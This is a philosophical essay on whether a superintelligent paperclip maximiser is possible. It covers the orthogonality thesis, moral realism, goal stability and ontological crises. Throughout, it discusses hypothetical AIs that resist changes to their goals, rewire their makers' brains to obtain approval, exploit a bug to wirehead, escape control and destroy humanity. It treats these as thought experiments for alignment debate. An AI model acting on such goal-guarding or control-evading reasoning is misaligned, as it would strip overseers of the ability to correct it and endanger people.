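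But the designer can succeed only if a possible machine exists for it to find. Neither an unlimited engineer nor a society that tried for a million years could design an overbalanced wheel that turns forever, and this does not make us doubt the conservation of energy. Armstrong says that these consequences merely illustrate how strong the original denial is. Mathematicians have defined AIXI, but we only imagine that it would succeed as a designer.

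Armstrong notes that some designs for AI systems as capable as people contain a separate *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a score. Programmers could replace one such rule with another. Other designs, like people, have no separate utility function. He argues that an AI with such a design could have any goal that some human has had, for instance if it were a digital copy of that person's brain.

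Armstrong then widens the range of goals with the example of a person held at gunpoint, who can be made to work very hard at almost anything without becoming more or less intelligent. He suggests putting the gunman and the victim into one program. One part measures progress towards *G* and threatens to erase the other, which is as intelligent as a person and wants above all to survive. The program as a whole then works for *G*.

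This is close to a construction, because Armstrong specifies the parts and how they fit together. But the part that does the thinking wants to survive, not to achieve *G*, so it has a reason to disable the part that threatens it. Armstrong counts a system as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, and by that standard the whole program has the goal *G*. If a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, the program may be only a counterpart of a real paperclip maximiser, though it might make just as many paperclips.

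His best argument about superhuman systems uses an *Oracle*, an AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. We could connect an Oracle to an AI of human ability with the goal *G*. The AI would ask the Oracle which option would do most for *G*, and then take it. Together they would be a superhuman agent with the goal *G*. Anyone who denies that such an agent is possible seems committed to saying that Oracles are impossible. That is hard to believe, because any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions.

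We still have to suppose that an Oracle is possible, but the rest of the design is quite ordinary. A critic could reply that nothing could predict so well without goals of its own, and that those goals would distort its answers. Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, not to have proved it.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

Bostrom's thesis and Armstrong's three steps are about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not about whether an agent would keep its goal. The usual argument that it would keep it runs as follows:

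1. The agent judges every option by how well it expects that option to serve its present final goal, *G*.
2. One of its options is to replace *G* with another goal, *H*.
3. If it did so, it would work for *H* from then on, and *G* would usually do worse.
4. So, judged by *G*, the change is usually a bad option, and the agent has a reason to reject it.

Yudkowsky's example is Gandhi, who does not want anyone to be murdered. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he could see that more people would die if he took it. In 2003 Bostrom used the same reasoning to argue that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly. He limited the argument to agents with a clearly identified top goal and noted that people may not have one.

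The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a similar argument around the time he coined the phrase "AI drives". *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro thinks almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification, though he discusses some exceptions.

Bostrom also lists exceptions, in which an agent might change its own goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises and let others verify the change so that they would trust it. It might want to become the kind of agent that cares about compassion. Or it might drop a part of its goal that takes up a lot of memory and will hardly ever matter.

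Several researchers have turned the argument into mathematics. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) argues that agents that can change their utility functions will not choose to, under some usual assumptions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a stronger result and shows how much an agent's choice depends on the way it judges its future.

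One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug. The agent can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every outcome the top score of 1. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a win scores 1 and a loss 0, and that each game counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. A future of unbroken wins is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the agent leaves its goal alone, it expects to win half its games, so that future is worth 5. If it uses the bug, it will stop caring how it plays and lose nearly every game.

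| Type of agent | How it judges its future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of using the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, without foreseeing that it will play differently | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, foreseeing that it will play differently | 5 | about 0 |

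The hedonistic agent uses the bug, the ignorant agent is indifferent, and the realistic agent keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent which starts with the best possible plan will change itself only in ways that serve its original utility function equally well. So for agents of this type, the argument that goals stay fixed does not depend on what anyone can imagine. Skill at planning does not guarantee a fixed goal, since the hedonistic agent may plan just as well. But the claim about paperclips requires only that *some* capable agents would keep their goals.

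The proof assumes that the agent knows what each change would do to it, and Everitt and colleagues consider only changes that the agent makes to itself. An agent may have strong reasons to resist its programmers and still be unable to stop them from changing it. It is also an open question whether an agent that is still learning about the world could meet the proof's conditions.

### Having all three together

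One unit of length divides the side of a square evenly, and another divides its diagonal evenly, but no unit divides both evenly. Similarly, one argument might show that an agent could be capable, another that it could have an arbitrary goal, and a third that it could keep that goal, but together they would not show that a single agent could combine all three.

Everitt and colleagues' model allows a very wide range of utility functions, and its realistic agent chooses the best possible plan and never acts against its original goal. If "intelligence" means only skill at planning, as Bostrom intends, the model is good evidence that our concepts do not rule out a paperclip maximiser.

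But in the model the agent simply has the best plan, while a real machine must find a good one with limited time and memory. The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes this point in the comments on Arbital. He thinks the only robust argument for the thesis concerns agents with unlimited computing power, and that it leaves open how efficient a real agent with an arbitrary goal could be. Perhaps much of a system's ordinary behaviour has to reflect its goals, so complicated goals slow it down. He expects human values to slow a system down more than the goal of making paperclips would.

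Yudkowsky was 99% confident in the thesis, which he counted as true if a paperclip maximiser could think at least 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano thought 99% was much too high, even if the maximiser had to be only 50% as efficient, though he would still call that weaker version very likely. They disagree mainly about how much capability an agent would lose by having an arbitrary goal, and an agent that lost only a little would still be very capable.

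Yudkowsky also argues that there is no known reason why agents with limited computing power could efficiently pursue happiness but not paperclips. A critic who suspects an illusion should therefore explain what a limited agent needs that an unlimited one doesn't, and why an agent that wanted only paperclips could not have it.

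## Whether high intelligence necessarily brings moral goals

Killing everyone on Earth to turn them into paperclips would be wrong, and we might expect an agent far more intelligent than any human to notice this and stop. If it would have to stop, a brilliant paperclip maximiser is impossible, however easy it is to picture. The argument goes as follows:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. (This is *moral realism*.)
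2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would know these truths.
3. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges an act right has some motivation to do it. (This is *moral internalism*.)
4. So any sufficiently intelligent agent has some motivation to do what is right, whatever else it wants.
5. A paperclip maximiser wants nothing except paperclips and whatever helps it to make them.
6. So no sufficiently intelligent agent is a paperclip maximiser.

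The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls a combination of premises like these the "Moral Realism Tall Order". His version of premise 3 is stronger because it requires moral knowledge to *compel* an agent to act. With the weaker premise, the argument rules out only an agent that cares about nothing but paperclips. An agent that is slightly reluctant to kill people but does it anyway would still be possible.

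If the argument is sound, it fits Yablo's pattern for modal illusions, because people who picture the maximiser overlook the fact that such an intelligent agent would know its project was wrong and would care. But the premises have to hold for every possible agent. If even one brilliant agent could miss the moral truth, or know it and not care, the argument fails to show that a paperclip maximiser is impossible, though such agents might be very rare.

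Philosophers are divided about the premises. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality. In it, 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, since Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. He adds that few philosophers now defend moral scepticism, the view that nobody can know moral truths. This gives some support to premise 2, but that premise claims much more than that *people* can know moral truths.

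The argument also rules out fewer frightening agents than it may seem to. Häggström recalls Bostrom's 2014 discussion of the possibility that the morally best outcome is the one with the most pleasure. A perfectly moral superintelligence might then convert all matter into the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are unlikely to be that arrangement, so the superintelligence would kill us too.

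### A genius who denies evolution

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a 2023 essay by a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that picturing a paperclip maximiser misleads us. We can also picture a being that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it denies. But we would expect a superintelligence to accept evolution, because anything that reasons well in general would get this right. The essay concludes that a superintelligence would similarly work out that making paperclips isn't worth doing.

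The comparison shows how much we can leave out when we imagine something. We can imagine the genius who denies evolution only by ignoring what it would conclude from studying fossils and DNA. Someone who imagines a paperclip maximiser probably hasn't considered what it would think after reading all of moral philosophy.

However, the genius has a false belief, which intelligence helps to correct, whereas the maximiser may have none. It may know exactly how much people want to live. Its goal is a mistake of the same kind only if there are truths about what is worth pursuing and learning them changes what an agent pursues. The argument was supposed to establish both of these claims.

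The essay tries to support this with Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, an attitude Parfit called *Future-Tuesday Indifference*. The man chooses a painful operation on a Tuesday over a milder one on a Wednesday, and no false belief explains his choice. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that "Tuesday" is only a name in a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought him irrational, since the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse of two pains. According to the essay, a fully rational being would lose this indifference, and for similar reasons would stop caring about paperclips.

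A commenter on the essay, "yefreitor", objects that Parfit was instead trying to refute the theory that people act rationally as long as they follow a consistent set of beliefs and preferences. The man does that and is still irrational, so the theory is false. This argument works only if the man has made no factual or logical mistakes, in which case more knowledge and better logic would not cure him. If he is possible, he is an example of what the orthogonality thesis allows.

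Bentham's Bulldog replies that a superintelligence would avoid this indifference for the same reason it would reason well about everything else. This assumes that intelligence includes the kind of rationality the man lacks.

Parfit's imagined man, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, has a practical problem. He books a painful operation for Tuesday, then desperately wants it to stop once it begins. An agent that keeps undoing its own plans will achieve less, so perhaps an excellent planner could not be like this for long. A paperclip maximiser does not have this problem, because its goal stays the same from day to day.

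The essay also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He rejects the "practically-relevant version" of the orthogonality thesis and accepts at most what he jokingly calls the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and credits it with helping to end slavery and emancipate women. He also says that the academics who supported the Nazis were mostly second-rate.

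The flight of great scientists from Nazi Germany is weaker evidence of a link between intelligence and morality than it seems. Many left because the Nazis persecuted Jews, whatever the scientists' own ethical views, and the Nobel-winning physicists Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark were enthusiastic Nazis. Even a perfect correlation among humans would not show that the link must hold for other minds.

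Neither writer says a paperclip maximiser is impossible, and their doubts are mainly about how likely one is. Aaronson compares it to people with an IQ of 180 who care mostly about heroin. He thinks an AI could master moral philosophy and never question its goal, but this would be a "nontrivial achievement". Bentham's Bulldog agreed with a commenter who suggested that the issue was probability, not possibility, and he gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of nearly 50%. Only the numbered argument would show that picturing a paperclip maximiser is a modal illusion.

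### Could it miss the moral truth?

The philosopher Richard Chappell objects to premise 2 in the comments on the essay. He distinguishes *procedural* rationality, which includes weighing evidence and avoiding incoherence, from *substantive* rationality, which means responding correctly to the reasons there are. He thinks procedural rationality is roughly intelligence and substantive rationality is roughly wisdom. Parfit's man may be procedurally rational but still very unwise.

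Chappell compares all possible beliefs to a huge spider's web with many clusters, each a set of beliefs that fit together as well as possible. Reasoning moves a thinker along the threads towards some cluster, but true beliefs have no distinguishing mark, so the thinker can't tell whether it has reached the right one. Someone who started in an arbitrary place would probably never reach the moral truth. Chappell thinks people can reasonably believe they are on the right track, but this depends on where they started and not just on their intelligence.

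Bentham's Bulldog answers that reasoning also lets us grasp new truths. A superintelligence would have to know mathematics and what is possible, and he thinks an agent that could discover those facts could discover moral facts too. Chappell replies that false views about possibility may turn out to be incoherent, but false moral views don't seem to be.

The square and its diagonal illustrate Chappell's point well. The belief that a square's side and diagonal share a common unit leads to a contradiction, but nobody has derived one from the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Still, Chappell's opponent can point out that mathematicians have to start from unproved axioms, some of which can be denied without contradiction. If mathematicians know that those axioms are true, they know it by some means other than checking for coherence, and there may be a similar way of knowing moral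 truths.

This reply means premise 2 could still be true, but it doesn't show that *every* intelligent agent would have this further ability. An agent could be excellent at engineering while accepting whichever axioms were most useful for its designs.

### Could it know and not care?

Hume's view that beliefs move people only when combined with a desire conflicts with premise 3. But an internalist can reject it, so we need an independent reason to choose between Hume's view and the premise.

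Everyday cases seem to support Hume here. Someone with severe depression may sincerely believe that she ought to visit a friend but have no motivation to go. Many internalists therefore claim only that a moral judgement motivates anyone who is psychologically normal or practically rational. Dung points out that a superintelligence might not meet such a condition. If internalists reply that every superintelligence must be practically rational, they again have to show that intelligence includes more than skill at reaching goals.

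In his main objection, Dung grants the strong version of internalism but denies that the conclusion follows. He considers *amoralists*, people who understand morality very well in theory but are unmoved by it. Such a person might teach ethics and give excellent advice. Strong internalists usually accept that such people could exist, and deny only that they make genuine moral judgements. When an amoralist says "I ought to keep my promise", he may mean only that other people would call this right.

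Dung reads internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not about what moral judgements cause. By definition, no bachelor is married, but that definition doesn't stop anyone from getting married. Similarly, strong internalism doesn't stop a superintelligence from saying that killing is wrong and then turning everyone into paperclips, but implies only that it did not sincerely judge that killing is wrong.

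A defender of the argument could answer that the superintelligence in this case does not know that killing is wrong, which contradicts premise 2. But then it is much less clear why we should accept premise 2. We might expect a superintelligence to know which acts people call wrong, what reasons they give, and what each moral theory implies. If that is enough for moral knowledge, premise 3 is doubtful, because an amoralist can know all of it. If moral knowledge also requires being motivated to act on it, premise 2 implies that every superintelligence is morally motivated, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

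The argument could avoid this difficulty if some intellectual discovery necessarily motivated whoever made it. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that pleasure might work like this, because someone who experienced it would see that it was more worth producing than paperclips. He thinks a superintelligence might well be conscious, and that if it were not, it might try to become conscious to find out what pleasure was like.

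This idea is more promising, since it is hard to imagine feeling agony without minding it. But minding one's own pain is different from minding other people's, so the essay also relies on Parfit's argument that the distinction between oneself and others is arbitrary. And an unconscious superintelligence that cared only about paperclips would have little reason to look for pleasure unless it expected this to help it make more paperclips.

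### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who fear superintelligent AI use "intelligence" in two senses. When they say a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean *general* intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. When they say intelligence can go with any goal, they mean *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. If Müller and Cannon are right, an argument that combines these two claims is invalid.

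Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, whose only goal is to win. People who worry about AI say it might realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. To have such ideas, the program must consider its situation beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't then also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They see no principled reason for it to have the first kind of thought but not the second.

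Häggström replies that an idea can be accessible to an agent in two ways. The agent may be able to consider the idea, or may also be able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider any idea that humans can. But greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because this is false. For an agent that wants only to win at Go, "killing all humans has negative utility" means that killing them would make it win fewer games, so the agent is right to reject the claim if killing them would not have that effect.

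He admits that this interpretation makes value relative to the agent's own goal. If there are objective truths about value, an agent that rejected them would be mistaken. So his reply works only if at least one of the three premises about morality is false.

Müller and Cannon also point out that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. This shows that general intelligence allows an agent to change its goals for moral reasons, but to rule out the maximiser they would have to show that intelligence requires the agent to do so. Many intelligent people reflect on their goals and keep them. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that an agent that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would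 have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier to do.

That answer avoids the difficulty by definition. It is equally true that any wheel that stops was never a perpetual-motion machine, but this does not show that a wheel could turn forever. Häggström concedes that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent could have a stable final goal of this kind.

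He also reports Armstrong's suggestion that there are positions between the two extremes. Perhaps intelligent agents that reflect on their goals tend to end up with one of several goals, depending on where they start. Those goals might include neither following the moral truth nor making paperclips. So the paperclip maximiser could be impossible even if intelligence does not make agents moral.

### Is there such a thing as fool's intelligence?

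Someone who imagines a brilliant paperclip maximiser may be imagining something that only looks intelligent, just as a substance can look like water without being water. Whether they could be making this mistake depends on what kind of word "intelligence" is.

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis usually define intelligence by what it does. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* says that "efficiency" would be a better word, and it treats "superintelligence" as another name for a "superefficient algorithm". On this definition, anything that performs as an intelligent agent would is intelligent, just as anything that keeps time is a clock, whatever it is made of. So nothing could perform just as well and yet be a "fool's intelligence" that we had mistaken for the real thing.

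This rules out only one kind of mistake. Worcester could not have mistaken anything for a working overbalanced wheel, and his wheel was still impossible. Also, Müller and Cannon quote Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, which requires success "in a wide range of environments", and nobody can picture that in one scene. Someone who imagines a machine outwitting its guards has imagined something clever, but it might fail at everything else.

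The other option is that "intelligence" works like "water". If people use the word for whatever underlying capacity explains how humans learn and reason, scientists might discover that this capacity depends on having certain values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects on similar grounds that the orthogonality thesis assumes an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung quotes, suggests that people's abilities to respond to evidence and to moral considerations may develop together, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If the two abilities are also connected in AI systems, removing the second might seriously damage the first.

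On this view, a machine that reasoned brilliantly without any such values would have fool's intelligence. This does not by itself show that the maximiser is impossible. The discovery would be about human intelligence, and we would need a further premise, like the one Salmon identified in the case of water, to conclude that intelligence could not have had a different nature. Railton also does not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

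The more serious problem is that Kripke explains an illusion by finding something that really is possible, such as a watery liquid made of XYZ. So a critic who says that people are imagining fool's intelligence accepts that a machine could invent, plan and make paperclips exactly as well as a superintelligence would. The critic only refuses to call the machine intelligent, and it could still turn the Earth into paperclips.

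When we imagine a superintelligence that says killing is wrong but doesn't care, a strong internalist can say that we have imagined "fool's moral judgement" and mistaken it for the real thing. This is a good explanation of why amoralists seem to make moral judgements, but it gives us no reason to think that such a machine could not exist.

To show that a *capable* paperclip maximiser is impossible, a critic needs an argument more like the one from conservation of energy, showing that nothing could perform so well unless it cared about something besides paperclips. Dung similarly argues that the critic must show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities.

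### What people expect of intelligent machines

Bostrom found his sand-counting AI easy to conceive of, but many people seem to expect intelligent machines to have better goals. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by the psychologists Myers and Everett, reports nine preregistered experiments with nearly 3,900 people, mainly in Britain.

In one experiment, Myers and Everett had 353 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, described as having either high or low intelligence. They told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had. Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate the agent's *moral competence*, such as its knowledge of moral norms, and its *moral motivation*, such as its concern to avoid harm and help others.

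Participants rated the more intelligent agents higher on both competence and motivation. After controlling for whether the agent was human, intelligence explained about half of the remaining variation in competence ratings and about 16% in motivation ratings. The competence result is expected, since an agent that is better at achieving its goals is probably also better at learning what people think is right. But the definition of intelligence gave participants no reason to think that a more intelligent agent would care more about other people.

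In another experiment, 362 people rated an agent of very low intelligence and then rated it again after a scientific breakthrough had made it superhumanly intelligent. Their ratings of its moral motivation rose considerably more for OmegaAI (an effect size of 1.07) than for Tom (0.56). Psychologists usually call an effect above 0.8 large. Another 365 people estimated directly how much such a breakthrough would change an agent. They also expected it to increase moral motivation, though not as much as moral competence, and to make the agent more dangerous.

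These results do not show that people think an immoral superintelligence is *impossible*. Myers and Everett asked how moral the agent would be, not whether it could be immoral. A participant who expected OmegaAI to be kind might still have found it easy to imagine a paperclip maximiser.

Myers and Everett refer to a "moral illusion" of intelligence, though they say that their argument does not require the orthogonality thesis to be true. People are under an illusion only if intelligence does not bring moral motivation, and the experiments cannot settle whether it does. But we can still ask whether people would expect intelligence to bring moral motivation even if it did not.

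People would probably expect a highly intelligent being to be moral. Most have encountered high intelligence only in other humans, who usually learn to reason and to behave decently as they grow up, and in AI systems trained to behave well. Myers and Everett report that more capable AI systems tend to agree better with people's moral judgements, but they attribute this largely to such training. They also cite a study by Koverola and colleagues in which people associated superhuman intelligence with immorality when that intelligence came from brain-enhancing technology. If people's expectations depend this much on the example, they are weak evidence that intelligence necessarily brings morality.

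The ease with which people imagine a paperclip maximiser is weak evidence that one could exist. Anyone can put "brilliant" and "wants only paperclips" into the same sentence, whether or not one mind could fit both descriptions.

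## Whether a fixed goal can survive learning and self-change

Someone who thinks there are no moral truths can still doubt that a paperclip maximiser is possible. To become very capable, it would have to learn a great deal about the world and probably redesign itself, while keeping the same goal throughout. Perhaps no agent could do both. If so, anyone who imagines one has missed a contradiction, as Frege did, or overlooked an offsetting factor, as Worcester did.

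### A machine that knows it makes mistakes

Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, claims to have found a contradiction. His main example is an AI that people build to make everyone happy, and that decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure, whether they like it or not. He argues roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence would know that its own reasoning is fallible. Its concepts have vague edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it often has to cut a search short.
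2. Its programmers tell it that the drip is the result of just such an error, and everything it knows about people supports them.
3. It goes ahead anyway, so it acts as if its conclusions could not be wrong.
4. It therefore accepts that it is fallible and behaves as if it were infallible.

Loosemore thinks that no coherent superintelligence could tolerate this. He also makes the good point that a machine that ignores overwhelming evidence about the drip has probably ignored evidence on other occasions, which makes it hard to see how it became superintelligent. He expects such a machine to notice the flaw and redesign itself. He assumes only that the machine is consistent, not that it shares human values.

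In effect, Loosemore is trying to describe the kind of blind spot that Yudkowsky said would make his own thesis false.

A commenter on the essay gave a reply that seems right. Suppose the programmers write a rule called B001 and build the machine to bring about as much B001 as possible. They hope that B001 matches what people mean by benevolence, but they have made a mistake and it doesn't. The machine can know all this and still pursue B001 without holding any false belief, because it was never trying to do what the programmers hoped.

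Loosemore answered that this just repeats the story he had refuted. But a machine that knows it is fallible has reason to doubt its plans, so it should check its calculations and try the drip on a few people first, in case the result is less B001 than it expected. It has no reason to doubt B001 itself unless it also has some other goal, such as doing what its programmers meant.

The argument works better against a machine whose final goal is to do what people mean. That machine could not install the drip if it knew that nobody wanted it. Loosemore also describes a program that checks with its makers before it acts. Yudkowsky had suggested that such a machine might rewire its makers' brains so that they say yes, and Loosemore asks why it wouldn't check with them before the rewiring. The objection is fair if the check covers every action and the designers have given it priority over efficiency,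 but it shows only that people could build a machine that asks first, which doesn't rule out a machine that acts without asking.

The only thing a paperclip maximiser does not revise is its goal, which is not a conclusion it drew from evidence. So someone who pictures one is not conflating two machines, one that learns from evidence and one that ignores it, as they would be if Loosemore were right.

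### What counts as a paperclip

A goal also has to fit the agent's picture of the world, and learning changes that picture. In 2011 Peter de Blanc gave the name *ontological crisis* to what happens when an agent adopts a better picture and its goal no longer has a clear meaning there. (An *ontology*, in this sense, is an agent's model of what the world contains.)

Suppose a factory AI models the world as a list of objects, each with a label such as "paperclip", "stapler" or "person". Its goal is to maximize the number of objects labeled "paperclip". Then it learns physics and replaces the list with a model that contains only atoms and their positions. No atom is labeled "paperclip", so the AI's rule for scoring outcomes has nothing to count. The AI must decide which arrangements of atoms are paperclips, but its old goal doesn't specify which.

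Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, lists several questions that such an agent would face. One is whether a paperclip still counts if it is only 20 nanometres long. If an ordinary clip is 32 millimetres long and weighs a gram, the tiny one is 1.6 million times shorter. It therefore needs about 4 × 10¹⁸ times less steel, or roughly 2,600 atoms. Here is what the agent could make from a tonne of steel on three interpretations of its goal:

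| What counts as a paperclip | Number from a tonne of steel |
|---|---|
| Wire of the right shape, at least 20 nanometres long | about 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Wire of the right shape and ordinary size | 1 million |
| Wire of the right shape and size that somebody could use to clip paper | 1 million at most, and none if there are no people or no paper |

Every clip the factory has made counts as a paperclip on all three interpretations, so the agent can't choose between them by looking at more clips. The usual argument that an agent will keep its goal doesn't help either, because it relies on the agent's count of paperclips, and there are three ways to count them. The agent will have a reason to keep an interpretation only after adopting it. The choice matters to us because on the third interpretation the agent would need to keep some people alive.

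The goal has become unclear but not contradictory, whereas a common unit for the side and diagonal of a square is impossible. An agent could pick an interpretation and carry on. De Blanc looked for a systematic way to choose one, by finding the translation between the old model and the new one that best preserves how things behave.

People's goals survive such changes too. Nobody stopped wanting water when chemists discovered that it is H2O. On Kripke's account, the word "water" had always applied to the stuff in the rivers, whatever that turned out to be, and designers might tie an agent's goal to a sample paperclip in the same way. Petersen objects that the designers would still have to say what it is to be "like" the sample, which could mean having the same shape, history or specks of dust on the surface. Speaks had to fill a similar gap for "water" by assuming that the word names a chemical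 kind.

But the designers could fill the gap in advance. Petersen accepts that they might specify the alloy, the shape and the range of sizes very precisely. An agent with that goal would have trouble only if it later stopped believing in atoms and distances. That could happen, but the risk is much smaller than for an agent whose goal depends on a list of labels.

Armstrong leaves this problem out of his defence of the orthogonality thesis. He starts from goals that an agent can measure, and notes that measuring a goal raises the *symbol grounding problem*, the problem of how symbols inside a machine come to stand for things outside it. He also points out that an agent can have an impossible goal, such as disproving modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". So even if an agent discovered that its goal made no sense, this would not show that such an agent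 is impossible, though it might not achieve much.

If no agent could get through an ontological crisis with its goal intact, people who picture a paperclip maximiser would be picturing a series of different goals with the same name. They would have assumed, without noticing, that the machine keeps their own idea of a paperclip as it learns, when it might not. But they would be wrong only about whether its goal is fixed, since an agent that started out wanting ordinary clips and ended up wanting septillions of tiny ones would be no less capable and no safer.

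### Goals that an agent has to work out

Petersen thinks vague goals might even lead an agent to become ethical. Most goals are too complicated for programmers to write down in full, so a superintelligence would have to learn its final goal. But it is hard to see how it could. If it changes its goal because the goal falls short of some standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal all along. If there is no standard, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this *Hume's dilemma*.

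Petersen's answer starts from the fact that people seem to learn what they want. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer more than money, we think his values have changed for the better. Even if we say that he always wanted happiness and has found a better way to get it, "happiness" is so vague that finding a way to get it is hardly different from working out what the goal is. Petersen suggests that the standard is *coherence*. The agent tries to make its beliefs and possible goals fit together as well as it can, and it can revise any of them.

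Coherence doesn't make an agent good by itself. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. He therefore needs several more steps:

1. A coherent agent relies on its future selves to cooperate with it.
2. Software can copy itself and exchange memories, so a machine will see no sharp line between a future self and a descendant with the same goal.
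3. The same is true looking back. The machine's designers aimed it at a goal, just as it aims its successors. Finding out what they wanted is therefore part of finding out what it wants, and they presumably wanted useful paperclips.
4. The designers were influenced by earlier people in the same way, and there is no sharp line between their goals and everyone else's.
5. So the machine will look for goals that make everyone's goals fit together as well as possible, which is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

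Petersen supports the first step with the example of Hortense, the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense knows that she will want to cancel her Tuesday operation when the day comes. She might hire thugs to drag her there, but her Tuesday self will know the whole plan. She seems more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference. The fourth step addresses the case of a mad scientist who builds the machine to turn everyone into paperclips.

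The third step is the weakest. A machine that wants paperclips cares what its successors want because this affects how many paperclips there will be. Its designers' past wishes don't affect this in the same way. People know that evolution shaped them to have children, yet many use contraception without feeling incoherent. Petersen could reply that a machine that doesn't yet know its own goal has little else to go on. That is plausible if the machine is trying to find out what its designers meant. But if it is only trying to be coherent, it could drop whichever of their wishes caused conflicts.

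The fourth step has a similar problem. There is no sharp line between day and night either, but they are still different.

Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, so he does not claim that an unethical one is impossible. His estimate is this low partly because so many claims would have to be true together. For example, if six independent claims each have an 82% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is only about 30%.

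He also makes an exception for goals simple enough that the agent doesn't have to learn them. He suspects that a superintelligence could not have such a goal, because what counts as its goal may depend on the very wide range of means it has for reaching that goal. But he admits that a precise specification of a paperclip might be enough, in which case, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble".

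If Petersen's argument is sound, someone who imagines a brilliant agent with a crude goal is imagining an agent that is still working out what it wants, and is assuming that it will stop before it finishes.

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argued in 2020 that a general AI may well change its final goal as it comes to understand the world better. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can operate without human guidance, but philosophers usually reserve the word for an agent that decides for itself what to aim at. Totschnig thinks an AI could be autonomous in this stronger sense. Opponents say that changing a goal is nearly always a bad way to achieve it. He replies that they rely on questionable assumptions about what goals are.

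The factory AI gives him some support, since it could not replace its model of the world without changing its goal. But he says only that an AI *may* change its goal, and to rule out a paperclip maximiser he would have to show that it *must*. If being fully autonomous means choosing one's own final goals, then a paperclip maximiser is not fully autonomous, but we would still need a reason to think that this makes it less capable.

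### Values that decide what to notice

If *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* is right, people who imagine a paperclip maximiser overlook the work of deciding what to think about, much as Worcester overlooked the work of shifting his weights.

A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns. There are therefore 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could examine more than a tiny fraction of these, and the real world offers far more options than chess. An agent therefore has to ignore nearly everything, but it can't examine everything first to see what is safe to ignore. This is one version of what AI researchers call the *frame problem*.

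According to the paper, animals deal with this problem by caring about particular things. A bat uses echolocation to catch insects and avoid obstacles. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Evolution has built up a huge number of these mechanisms, and no single score combines them.

An agent that cared only about paperclips would lack such a filter. To remove every obstacle to its goal, it would have to consider an endless list that includes hurricanes, rust, termites and software bugs. It would also have to consider how its solutions affect one another. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but increases the risk of rust.

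Loosemore makes a related point about people, the only general intelligences he could count, of whom there were about seven billion. He thinks they reason by balancing many weak constraints, and that nobody has built a general intelligence that works by maximising an explicit score.

The evolutionary part of this argument is about how the minds we know arose. Birds, bats and insects all fly by flapping living wings, but this didn't make aeroplanes impossible.

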